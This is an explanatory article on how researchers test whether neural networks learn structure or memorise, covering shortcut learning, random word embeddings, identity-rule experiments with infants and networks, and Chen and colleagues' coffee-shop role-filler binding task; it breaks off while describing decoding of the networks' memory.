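# Testing whether neural networks learn structure or memorise: random word vectors, shifted positions and chance rates

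## What a test of structure has to rule out

A neural network is a program made of many small computing units, and its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network answers many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after errors to bring the answers closer to the right ones. A network trained on stories may answer questions about new stories well because it has learned how the events in them fit together, or because it has stored particular words or the places where answers usually appear. Researchers can't tell which from a good score alone, so they use questions with made-up words, such as "Clkwef ordered a plate of talsk. Who is the customer?"

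People answer "Clkwef" without knowing what either odd word means. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Schema Learning by Neural Networks*, gave the sentence as an example of what humans do easily, and tested whether networks could do the same. (Their networks received the code word "QSubject" where a person would read "Who is the customer?")

### Structure, memorisation and shortcuts

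The sentence "Alice ordered a tea from Bob" describes a situation with three roles, which are customer, drink and barista. Researchers call the words that occupy these roles fillers. Role-filler binding means working out and remembering which filler occupies which role in a given text. Knowing which words appear is not enough, because "Bob ordered a tea from Alice" contains the same words with the customer and barista swapped. In *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) define a model as having this ability if it can recall whatever filler the text puts in a role, even when the pairing goes against the correlations in its training examples.

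The same approach gives a working definition of structure. A network has learned the structure of a kind of text if its answers stay right when the words, their positions and their usual pairings change. In symbols, let f(s, q) be the network's answer to query q about story s, and let π be a renaming that replaces each filler wherever it occurs. For a network that answers correctly to begin with, structure requires

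f(π(s), q) = π(f(s, q)).

If Alice is renamed Clkwef throughout the story, the answer "Alice" must become "Clkwef". The equation also covers changed pairings, because π can swap Alice and Bob. Shifted positions need a different condition. If s′ is the story s with a meaningless word inserted somewhere, the answer must stay the same: f(s′, q) = f(s, q).

To show that it has learned structure, a network must answer correctly both when words are renamed and when their positions shift. The rule "return the second word" works under every renaming, but fails once an added meaningless word moves the answer to third place. Adding words doesn't affect the rule "always return Alice", which instead fails when Alice is renamed. Both rules are memorisation, which here means that the answer depends on particular words or positions from training. These definitions don't specify what happens inside the network,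 and a network may meet them for some changes but not others.

Memorisation of this kind is an example of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a "shortcut", a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under more demanding tests. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the corners. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated which rule the researchers intended, so the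 failure was due at least as much to the data as to the network.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, formally define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. Suppose the intended rule accepts any block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set holds all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings makes no mistakes in training, but it rejects 000111 and every longer valid string. The list can be shorter than a procedure that compares the lengths of two blocks, so a learner that favours simple rules may well learn the list.

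Researchers usually divide their examples at random, train the network on one part (the training set) and score it on the rest (the test set). This catches a network that has only memorised whole examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, points out that with the common 80/20 split, a shortcut is equally present in both parts.

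A network can score well on unseen examples and still fail on longer ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to evaluate nested expressions by writing out every step. On unseen expressions whose working was no longer than in training, it got at least 99.6% of final answers right. When the working ran 25 to 50% past the training limit, accuracy fell to 24.5%. The drop alone does not prove that the network used a shortcut, since the length was new. But a second network of the same design, which saw only the sub-problem it was working on, got 99.3% right on the same long expressions, so the individual steps had not become harder.

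Text offers many shortcuts. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing them, lists several that earlier researchers had found, among them words that tend to go with a particular label, overlap between two passages, position, and style. For questions about who did what in a story, there are three main ways to score without the structure:

- Remembering words. If Alice was the customer in most training stories, "Alice" is a good answer whenever she appears.
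- Remembering positions. Every story in the 2018 experiments opened with the word "begin" and then the customer's name, so a network that had to name only the customer could always return the second word.
- Guessing from a short list. If only three words can count as answers, a blind guess is right a third of the time.

The simplest way to prevent a network from succeeding by memorising words is to test it with words that never occurred in training. Training and test sets that share none of the tested words have disjoint vocabularies. Only the fillers are new, and the rest of the text stays familiar, so "ordered" still means that somebody is ordering. Whether a word counts as new depends on how words are input to the network.

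### Words as lists of numbers

A network computes with numbers, so each word has to enter as a list of numbers, or vector, called the word's embedding. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the term only for vectors that capture meaning, but researchers who use random vectors apply it to any vector that stands for a word. The table shows three ways to represent three words, using invented numbers.

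| Word | One-hot | Pretrained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (1, 0, 0) | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | (0.48, −0.60, 0.64) |
| Bob | (0, 1, 0) | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | (−0.60, 0.00, 0.80) |
| tea | (0, 0, 1) | (0.00, 0.28, 0.96) | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) |

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

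cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Every vector in the table has length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their entries.

A one-hot vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, with one position for each word in the vocabulary, so any two different words have a cosine of 0. Krishna (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, gives the example of "motel" and "hotel", which mean nearly the same thing but have one-hot vectors with no overlap. One-hot vectors suit a test of structure because they contain no information about meaning. However, a new word activates an input that training never used, which prevents generalisation.

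Pretrained embeddings come from earlier training on other text. The program word2vec, for instance, adjusts each word's vector to resemble those of the words that occur near it, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In the table, Alice and Bob have a cosine of 0.96, while Alice and tea have a cosine of 0.17. This similarity is useful for most purposes, but in a test of structure a network could use it to find the customer by looking for a vector that resembles a person's name, paying little attention to how the sentence is built. In *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, an earlier draft of the 2021 paper, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) say they avoided pretrained vectors because a network might extract hints about the structure from them.

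A random embedding only identifies a word. In the table, Alice is about as close to tea (0.21) as to Bob (0.22), and both values are due to chance. Chen and colleagues drew 50 numbers for each word from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then scaled the vector to length 1. The cosine between two such vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14. Different words therefore lie well apart and don't cluster by category, such as names or drinks.

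The network's output is also a vector, and it rarely matches any word's vector exactly. The experimenter therefore computes its cosine similarity with each candidate word's vector and takes the closest word as the answer. Suppose a network that uses the random vectors in the table outputs (0.5, −0.4, 0.7). This output has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with Alice, 0.40 with tea and 0.27 with Bob, so the answer is "Alice".

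This read-out, which picks the candidate answer closest to the network's output, suits a test with new words. A network with one output unit for each known word could never output "Clkwef", whereas here it only has to produce something close to the vector it received for Clkwef a moment earlier. A rough copy is enough as long as no other candidate is closer. The read-out always returns a candidate, even when the output is noise, so the score has to be judged against the number of candidates.

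### The networks under test

To answer a question at the end of a story, a network has to carry the fillers forward from where they occurred, and the main designs do this differently.

A recurrent network processes one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it recomputes at each step from the new word and the previous state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this state as a memory that can in principle retain information from the beginning of the text. In practice it tends to hold mostly recent information.

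A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a second vector for information worth keeping. Learned filters called gates control this vector. One erases information that is no longer useful, another adds new information, and a third selects what is relevant to the current step.

A network with external memory writes to and reads from a separate store as it processes a sequence, while its trained weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues tested two designs. Fast Weights adds a table of rapidly changing numbers that links items to one another, and the Differentiable Neural Computer has separate memory slots, which they compare to a "mental scratchpad".

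At each step, a transformer uses an operation called attention to determine how much to draw from every earlier word, however far back, so it doesn't need to compress the past into one running state. This is the core design of today's large language models. Access to all the earlier words also exposes a transformer to more cues, and Yang and colleagues mention repeated formatting and regularities in where answers appear.

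### Which shortcut each defence blocks

Random embeddings prevent a network from relying on remembered words only if the test stories contain vectors that it has never received. A random vector that stays the same from training to test still identifies its word, and the network can memorise it as easily as a name. To avoid this, the experimenter can use separate vocabularies for training and test or draw new vectors for every story. Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that the new random vectors also come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a failure on them is hard to attribute to an unfamiliar kind of input.

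Inserting a nonsense word at a random point in the story makes it harder for a network to succeed by memorising positions. Every later word moves along one place, so a rule such as "return the ninth word" becomes unreliable. The protection is partial because earlier words stay where they were, and Chen and colleagues describe its purpose only as robustness to small shifts. Their stories also vary in which events occur, which can move a filler by several places.

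The chance rate is the accuracy of uniform random guessing over the candidate set, or 1/N for N candidates. It doesn't prevent guessing, but it shows how much of a score guessing could have produced. An accuracy of 30% is no better than chance if there are three candidates, but it is far above the 2% expected from guessing among fifty.

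## Identity rules tested on items never seen in training

In a well-known early test with disjoint vocabularies, the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues played invented syllables to 16 seven-month-olds in 1999. Each infant listened for about two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one identity rule, a rule about which items in a sequence are the same. Some heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", half in the familiar pattern and half in the other. While each sentence repeated from a loudspeaker, a light flashed in front of the speaker, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked toward it.

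Of the 16 infants, 15 looked longer when the pattern changed, and the average looking times were 9.0 seconds for the changed pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one. An infant who had only remembered syllables would have found both kinds of sentence equally new. Two more experiments tested simpler explanations. In the first experiment, the test sentences and some of the training sentences shared a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants, so the second used test syllables whose distinguishing sounds had not varied in training. The third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not tell them apart just by listening for doubling. In the second experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, and in the third all 16 did.

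Marcus and colleagues concluded that the infants had learned a rule with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". The infants could not have relied on statistics about which syllable follows which, because none of the test syllables had occurred in training. The researchers also trained simple recurrent networks, a popular design at the time, but these could not tell the two kinds of test sentence apart. They limited their claim to networks of this kind, which have no explicit variables, and left open whether other designs could succeed.

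Replies came within months. Altmann and Dienes suggested that the infants' thinking might not differ much from statistical learning. Marcus's group had already objected to an earlier network by Altmann and Dienes because it needed correct examples in the new vocabulary, which the infants never got. Seidenberg and Elman argued that understanding how a network behaves and why mattered more than the label Marcus gave it. Twenty years later, Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, still described the debate as unsettled.

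The infant result has become less certain. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds at the unfamiliar pattern and 6.52 at the familiar one. The researchers calculated that the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which counts as moderate evidence against an effect. But the syllables were synthetic English, which may have been too strange for infants in the Netherlands, and an earlier meta-analysis of more than 60 experiments did find an overall effect, along with signs that failed studies had gone unpublished. Whether a network can extend ABA to new items doesn't depend on what infants can do.

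### Why one-hot inputs defeat a network on new items

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agree in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that the networks in the original debate could not extend an identity rule to new items. They attribute the failure to researchers representing the items as one-hot vectors or lists of features.

Their argument rests on how training changes a weight. A hidden unit, one of the computing units between input and output, multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. After each example, the usual training algorithm changes the weight by

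Δwᵢ = −η δ xᵢ,

where η is a small step size and δ measures how fast the error grows as the unit's total increases. The change is proportional to the input, so an input of zero leaves its weight as it was.

Suppose the vocabulary is "ga", "li" and "wo", the starting weights are 0.10, −0.20 and 0.30, and η times δ is 0.05. One training step on "ga", whose one-hot input is (1, 0, 0), lowers the first weight to 0.05 and leaves the other two unchanged. If "wo" never occurs in training, its input is always zero, and its weight is still 0.30 afterwards. (Some training methods also shrink every weight a little at each step, but this adds no information about the rule.) When "wo" first appears in the test, its input is 1, and the hidden unit receives a random value set before training.

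In a same/different task, the network has to decide whether two items are identical. It has separate inputs for the first and second items, so an item never seen in training, such as "wo", has two sets of untrained weights. Because these sets are random and unrelated, the hidden units don't encode (wo, wo) as any more alike than (wo, fe), and the network's answer is a guess.

Yes/no features cause the same problem, though less often. A network trained on red squares and blue circles can handle a blue square, because it has trained weights for "blue" and for "square". But if training had included no circles, the weights for "circle" would still be random. A measured quantity such as height is safer, because one input covers every height and is never zero.

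With a random embedding, almost every number in a word's vector is nonzero. If "ga" enters as (0.48, −0.60, 0.64), the same training step changes the three weights to 0.076, −0.170 and 0.268. A new word's vector then passes through weights that every training example has adjusted. The network can therefore generalise, but it may not, because the weights may have settled on something other than the rule. A possible objection is that the training vectors already span the input space, so a new vector is only a mixture of old ones.

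One-hot codes prevent generalisation only in some networks. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, note that random vectors are equivalent to one-hot vectors passed through a fixed table of random numbers, because the single 1 picks out one row of the table. If the same fixed table is used at every position, a new word has the same vector in both positions where it occurs, and later weights can compare the two. Generalisation fails when trainable weights apply to only one word in one position.

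### Learning "same" and "different" from random vectors

Geiger and colleagues tested whether networks would learn the comparison by using training and test vocabularies that had no items in common. In the first experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units received two random vectors of 10 numbers each, joined end to end, and classified them as the same or different. Half of the pairs were identical in both training and test, so a network that gave one answer every time would score 50%. No training pair occurred twice.

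On new vectors, accuracy rose above 50% almost at once, but the network needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. It learned faster when the researchers first adjusted the random vectors to encode 3, 5 or 10 arbitrary yes/no properties, and 10 helped most. This preparation gave the vectors some organisation but no information about equality, and the network also succeeded without it.

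A small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand shows how ordinary weights can detect equality. It takes two vectors of two numbers each, a and b, and multiplies the joined list (a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂) by a matrix of weights, with a row for each input number and a column for each hidden unit:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Fourth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
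| a₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The four results are a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂. A standard operation called ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and the network adds up the rest. The total, s, equals |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, so it is zero only if the vectors are identical. A final step called softmax turns s into two probabilities, eˢ/(eˢ + 1) for "different" and 1/(eˢ + 1) for "same".

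For the equal pair a = b = (0.6, 0.8), all four results are 0, so s = 0 and the output is (0.5, 0.5). If b is instead (0.8, −0.6), the results are −0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and −1.4. ReLU leaves 1.4 and 0.2, so s = 1.6 and the output is (0.83, 0.17). If an exact tie counts as "same" and everything else as "different", the network classifies every possible pair correctly, including pairs of items that did not exist when somebody chose the weights.

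An exact tie is a fragile signal, and a trained network normally has to score one answer higher than the other. Geiger and colleagues prove that a network of this type can't then be perfect, because its outputs change continuously with its inputs. If it accepts the pair (x, x), it also accepts x paired with any vector close enough to x. Better weights can narrow this margin of error but never remove it. Such a network therefore meets the renaming condition only for items that are not too close together. Random vectors of 10 numbers are rarely that close, so the flaw should hardly affect a test score.

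### Sequences and pairs of pairs

The same/different network learned from labelled examples of both kinds, but the infants heard only sentences that followed their pattern. To match the infants more closely, Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM on ABA sequences alone. With 20 items, there are 20 × 19 = 380 such sequences in which A and B differ.

At each step, the network output a vector as its prediction of the next item, and training reduced the squared distance between this vector and the actual next item's vector. In the test, the researchers started a sequence with a new item x. They took the training or test item nearest to each output as the network's prediction. A continuation was correct if it was any item other than x, then x, then the end-of-sequence marker. Random guessing would rarely produce a correct continuation, since x was only one item in the whole vocabulary.

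An LSTM can in principle apply an identity rule to new items. Geiger and colleagues specify weights that open the gates to store the first item, close them to the second, and output the stored vector in third place. Training also produced networks that succeeded, but only after tens of thousands of examples, with each of the 380 sequences repeated dozens of times. People in experiments on sequence rules typically get dozens to hundreds of examples. The networks became nearly perfect on the training sequences long before they could handle new items, so anyone who looked only at the training score would have concluded too early that they had learned the rule.

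The researchers also tried a harder problem, in which the network received two pairs of vectors. It had to answer "yes" if the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they matched in only one. The psychologist David Premack had suggested in 1983 that this kind of reasoning might depend on language. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples to learn the task, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000.

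Reusing a network that had already learned simple equality was much more efficient. Geiger and colleagues applied it to each pair separately, then applied the same weights to the two resulting hidden vectors. This combination scored above chance before any training on the new task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples.

The hand-built matrix suggests where the head start comes from. It gives every equal pair the same hidden vector, all zeros, so a second comparison correctly finds that two equal pairs match and that an equal pair doesn't match an unequal one. But two unequal pairs usually produce different hidden vectors, so the second comparison wrongly reports a mismatch. Two unequal pairs were also the hardest case for the trained networks. The transfer depended partly on the researchers, who had arranged the parts by hand to fit the task.

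These experiments refute the claim that a network needs built-in symbolic operations to extend an identity rule to new items. They show what is possible under good conditions, and typical performance may be worse. Geiger and colleagues searched over learning rates, network sizes and vector lengths, and for each experiment they graphed only the best setting, averaged over 20 runs. As they acknowledge, identity is also a very simple structure, too simple to expose the failures that even the best networks of the time had on other tests of systematic generalisation. Each item also had only one vector, so "same" meant numerically identical, and the results don't extend to recognising the same apple in two photographs.

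### How many different items training must include

The same/different experiment used an unlimited supply of random vectors. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) measured how networks perform as the number of training items shrinks. They used 100 pictures of written characters, withheld up to 98 of them from training, and tested networks on problems containing only the withheld pictures. One task was same/different. In another, the network saw a row of three pictures in an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern and had to complete a second row in the same pattern, choosing from four pictures.

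The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) learns the rule with an LSTM that never receives the pictures themselves. At each step, the LSTM produces a vector called a key, and the network stores it in an external memory next to the vector for the current picture. When another picture arrives, the network compares its vector with the stored ones and returns the stored keys to the LSTM, weighted towards the closest match, along with a measure of how good the match is. In an ABA row, the third picture brings back the key from the first step, and the LSTM can learn to respond to that key's return.

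The table compares the ESBN with three other designs. The Neural Turing Machine is an LSTM with an external memory that is not divided into keys and pictures. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten trained networks.

| Network | Same/different, 50 withheld | 95 withheld | 98 withheld | Identity rules, 50 withheld | 85 withheld | 95 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
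| ESBN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 97.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 100.0 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 64.9 |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 69.4 | 54.8 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 62.5 |
| Chance rate | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With 50 training pictures, all four designs did well on new pictures, so a test that withheld only half the pictures would not have shown the differences between them. Those differences appeared with only five or two training pictures. In the same/different task, withholding pictures also reduced the number of training problems, from 18,810 with none withheld to 4 with 98 withheld, so the failures could be due to too few pictures or too few problems. The identity-rule task suggests that too few pictures is the more likely cause, because the LSTM's score fell from 92.1% with 15 training pictures to 62.5% with five,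 while the number of training problems fell only from 10,000 to 8,640.

Although chance is 25%, the scores of 62 to 67% on the identity rules are no evidence that the three ordinary designs with five training pictures used the pattern in the first row. The right answer is always a picture already in the second row. A network that ignored the first row and chose any picture from the second would always be right on AAA problems and right at least half the time on the others. With equal numbers of the three patterns, it would score at least 67%.

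The ESBN's near-perfect scores show the value of building item comparison into a network, which is different from the network learning to compare. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), a companion study by the same three researchers, attributes the advantage to the ESBN's divided memory. A Neural Turing Machine that read from its memory in the same way, but had only one store, did little better than a plain LSTM.

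The scores in the table also depend on first rescaling the picture vectors within each problem relative to one another. Without this step, the ESBN stayed at 50% on same/different but still reached 95.2% on identity rules with 95 pictures withheld. On the same identity-rules test, the transformer dropped from 67.1% to 38.6% without the rescaling.

Webb and colleagues also replaced the trained part that turns pictures into vectors with a fixed random one. The ESBN then scored 100% on identity rules however many pictures they withheld from training, but the transformer scored only 47.8% even with none withheld. Success with one kind of vector therefore doesn't guarantee success with another. Similar pictures could still have similar vectors, so these were not fully random embeddings.

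A plain network may need only a handful of items if training changes its hidden units enough. Tong and Pehlevan trained networks with one hidden layer on same/different problems, using only L different random vectors, and drew new vectors for every test pair. They varied what they call learning richness, the extent to which training changes the network's internal representations. A number γ that divides the output controls it: a larger γ makes the output smaller, so the weights have to move further to fit the training answers. For rich training with at least three vectors, they estimate the test accuracy as

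½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula gives about 91% for three training vectors and 97% for five. The length of the vectors doesn't appear in it, and in simulations length made no difference to richly trained networks. Under "lazy" training, in which the hidden units barely change, the number of vectors needed can grow with the square of their length.

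Rich training produces weights much like those in the hand-built matrix. Some hidden units have opposite weights for the two items, so the contributions cancel when the items are equal. Others have matching weights for both items and respond when the items are equal.

Tong and Pehlevan also added noise, so that two copies of an item were no longer exactly alike, and compared their networks with two ideal observers. The memorising observer assumes that every item comes from the training set, while the other allows for new items. With enough training vectors, the richly trained networks matched the observer that allows for new items. Lazier networks usually levelled off at a lower accuracy, though with more noise they tended to beat the memorising observer.

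Richer training also helped on pictures of random dot patterns and rotated shapes not seen in training. Another test used photographs from unfamiliar categories, and two pictures only had to show the same kind of thing to count as "same". The network with the richest training did worst on this test, possibly because it had fitted individual training pictures too closely.

Puebla and Bowers found in 2022 that large pretrained image networks also did not reliably apply the same/different relation to new kinds of shape. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) uses their design, which leaves one kind of shape at a time out of training, to test a six-layer convolutional network, a standard type of network for images. The network was trained by meta-learning, which uses many versions of a task to find starting weights that adapt quickly to another version.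 The study concludes that convolutional networks can learn the relation in this way.

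## Coffee-shop stories with randomly generated words

An identity rule only requires a network to compare items and sometimes repeat one. To answer a question about a story, a network also has to work out each item's role, keep several items apart, and return the right one. Chen and colleagues introduced a task of this kind in 2018 and developed it in their 2019 draft and 2021 article. Networks had already learned role-filler binding, but according to the 2021 article, they either received a label giving each filler's role or answered questions only about fillers from their training stories. The coffee-shop task removes both kinds of help.

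### How the generator builds a story

The stories come from Coffee Shop World, a program that writes accounts of poetry night at a café. It uses a graph, which is a set of states joined by arrows. Each state is an event, such as ordering a drink or sitting down, and each arrow leads to an event that can come next. The program starts at the first state and follows the arrows to the last, choosing at random when more than one leads out of a state. In these experiments, every available arrow was equally likely.

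PrincetonCompMemLab, the Princeton University laboratory that developed the program, gives the same story in two forms in its documentation. The English version begins "Mariko walked into the coffee shop on poetry night", and Mariko then finds an empty chair next to Sarah. In the symbolic version, the scene with the chair is "Mariko Sit_down Sarah". The networks received symbolic stories, with the code word for each event before the names.

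These code words are the frame words, which stay the same in every story while the fillers after them change. The six roles are the Subject (the customer whose evening the story follows), Friend, Emcee, Poet, Drink and Dessert. The table lists the eleven states, with one of Chen and colleagues' sample stories in the last column.

| Event | Frame word and roles | Sample story |
|---|---|---|
| The story begins | begin [Subject] | begin Alice |
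| The Subject orders a drink | order_drink [Subject] [Drink] | – |
| The drink is too expensive | too_expensive [Subject] | – |
| The Subject sits with a friend | sit_down [Subject] [Friend] | sit_down Alice Bob |
| The emcee introduces the poet | emcee_intro [Emcee] [Poet] | – |
| The poet performs | poet_performs [Poet] | poet_performs Chris |
| The Subject declines to perform | subject_declines [Subject] | – |
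| The Subject performs | subject_performs [Subject] [Friend] | subject_performs Alice Bob |
| The friends say goodbye | say_goodbye [Subject] [Friend] | say_goodbye Alice Bob |
| The Subject orders dessert | order_dessert [Subject] [Dessert] | – |
| The story ends | end [Subject] | end Alice |

The graph allows 24 different sequences of states, which fits four independent choices (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). The Subject sits down at once, after ordering a drink, or after ordering one and finding it too expensive. The emcee may or may not introduce the poet, the Subject performs or declines, and there may or may not be a dessert.

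The query "QPoet" follows the sample story, and the correct answer is Chris. The name occurs only once, as the seventh of the story's 15 words, and five of the eight words after it are also names. The researchers inserted a meaningless padding word at a random point to shift the positions, and added more padding before the query so that all inputs had the same length.

Nothing in the input labels Chris as the Poet. The network has to learn from other stories that the filler after "poet_performs" has this role. The query doesn't name a role until the last word, so the network has to keep every filler that might be the answer. The sample story has three of these, and the fullest stories have six.

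When the query arrives, the network outputs 50 numbers. It is right if Chris's vector is closer to this output than any other candidate's.

A filler's position depends on which events come before it. In the conference poster *Generalized Schema Learning in Neural Networks*, Chen, Lu and colleagues give another sample story, in which the emcee, Cal, introduces the poet, Deb. "Deb" is the eighth word and appears again as the tenth, so a network that always returned the seventh word would answer "Cal".

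### What random vectors remove and what they leave

Chen and colleagues made each word's vector by drawing 50 random numbers from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to length 1. The vectors carry no information about how words are used elsewhere, so a network can identify a filler's role only from its place in the story.

The frame words and query words also have random vectors, but these stay the same in every story, in both training and test. A network can therefore learn that "poet_performs" comes before the Poet, and that "order_drink" comes before the Subject and then the Drink. Chen and colleagues intended this, because they wanted networks to learn the usual course of an evening and then apply it to new people and drinks. But passing the test shows only that a network can handle new participants in familiar events, and it might fail if "poet_performs" had a new vector.

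Fixed frame words also make new fillers easier to recognise. If every filler in a story has a new vector, any vector the network has not received before must be a filler. The network still has to work out the filler's role, but it doesn't have to learn which words are fillers.

### Three experiments with different fillers

Chen and colleagues tested a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a Fast Weights network and a Differentiable Neural Computer. Each had 50 hidden units, and they trained each one three times. In limited filler training, the stories used a fixed pool of six fillers for each role. In unlimited filler training, every filler received a new random vector in every story. The table gives the set-ups and results from the 2021 article.

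| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fillers | Six per role | The same six per role | New vectors in every story |
| Test fillers | Same pool as in training | A separate pool | New vectors in every story |
| Training set | 63,175 stories | The same 63,175 stories | 112 story frames |
| Test set | 15,794 stories | 3,658 stories | 112 story frames |
| Chance rate | 2% | 2% | 0.8% |
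| Plain recurrent network | Succeeds | 0% | No query reliably |
| LSTM | Succeeds | 0% | Subject query only |
| Fast Weights | Succeeds | 0% | All six queries |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | Succeeds | 0% | All six queries |

For Experiment 1, the researchers generated 5,000 stories for each of the 24 sequences, removed duplicates, and trained the networks on 80% of the rest. The test stories were new to the networks, but every word in them had appeared in training. All four networks scored far above chance, and the plain recurrent network was the slowest to learn. If the researchers had tested only on an ordinary random split like this one, they would have concluded that all four designs can bind roles to fillers.

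Experiment 2 used the same training stories but took its test fillers from a separate pool. The networks still did well on the training stories, but none of them answered any test query correctly. Random guessing would have been right 2% of the time. The networks did worse than that because they always answered with a filler from the training pool, which was never correct in the test.

The small size of the pool helps explain this. With only six possible Subjects, a network can learn six output vectors and select one. Selecting requires it to carry forward less than three bits of information, whereas copying an arbitrary filler exactly requires 50 numbers. Both methods give the right answers in training, so the training stories do not favour copying. Selecting is a shortcut in the sense defined earlier, and no number of extra stories from the same pool would penalise it.

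In the 2018 experiments, Chen and colleagues also trained networks on stories that always ended with the Subject query, which a network could answer by returning the second word. Networks trained on a small pool still failed when the names were new, so the failure wasn't due to the difficulty of finding a role whose position changes.

Experiment 3 never reused a filler vector in another story, so memorising fillers did not help. Under the earlier definition of structure, unlimited filler training applies a new renaming to every training story, so a network can reduce its errors only by learning something that works under many renamings.

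The 112 story frames are all the possible pairs of a state sequence and a query about a role that occurs in it. Every sequence has a Subject, a Friend and a Poet, which accounts for 72 pairs. If the four choices described above are right, a Drink occurs in 16 sequences, an Emcee in 12 and a Dessert in 12, which accounts for the other 40. Since the training and test sets each had 112 frames, they must have used the same frames. The experiment therefore tested new fillers only in familiar sequences, so its results can't show how the networks would handle a new sequence.

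Under these conditions the four designs no longer performed alike. The Fast Weights network and the Differentiable Neural Computer learned all six queries, while the LSTM learned only the Subject query. Chen and colleagues report that the plain recurrent network did not consistently succeed on any query, although it had learned the Subject query in 2018. The Subject is the easiest role because it always appears in the same place. The 2018 paper describes the Emcee and the Dessert as the hardest roles because they do not appear in every story and have no fixed place when they do.

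The two successful networks learned the queries one after another, so their accuracy rose in steps, starting with the Subject and continuing with harder roles such as the Poet. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because strong relations between input and output are learned before weak ones, as earlier theoretical work showed for simple linear networks. Most of the LSTM's wrong answers named the Subject, but the Fast Weights network tended to name the Emcee when the query was about the Dessert, and vice versa. It had apparently kept both fillers but confused the queries.

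The pattern also held with a different set of stories. For the 2019 draft, Chen and colleagues used 47,135 training stories in the first experiment and 55,448 in the second, and replaced the Differentiable Neural Computer with a simplified Neural Turing Machine. After limited training, all networks again handled familiar fillers and failed on new ones. After unlimited training, only the two designs with external memory answered all six queries.

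### How external memory holds the fillers

A Fast Weights network has a hidden state h of 50 numbers and a 50 × 50 table A of rapidly changing weights. In its basic form, the table changes after each word by

A_new = λ A_old + η h hᵀ,

where λ is a number slightly below 1 that makes old contents fade, and η sets how strongly the network writes new ones. The term h hᵀ, called an outer product, is a table that contains the product of every pair of entries in h. When the network later multiplies A by its current state q, the result is a sum of its earlier states. Each earlier state hᵢ counts in proportion to hᵢ · q, the sum of the products of its entries with those of q, so the states most like the current one dominate. If the state produced by "QPoet" resembles the state produced by the Poet's name after "poet_performs", the table returns something close to the earlier state, which contains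 information about the name.

The Differentiable Neural Computer in the 2021 experiments had 128 memory slots of 20 numbers each. An LSTM, called the controller, processes the words and determines at each step how strongly to write to and read from each slot.

To find out where the networks stored the fillers, Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct them from the networks' internal numbers, a method called decoding. They made 100 stories with identical frame words and different fillers, and recorded the hidden state after every word. They also recorded the 2,500 numbers in the Fast Weights network's table and the 2,560 numbers in the Differentiable Neural Computer's slots.

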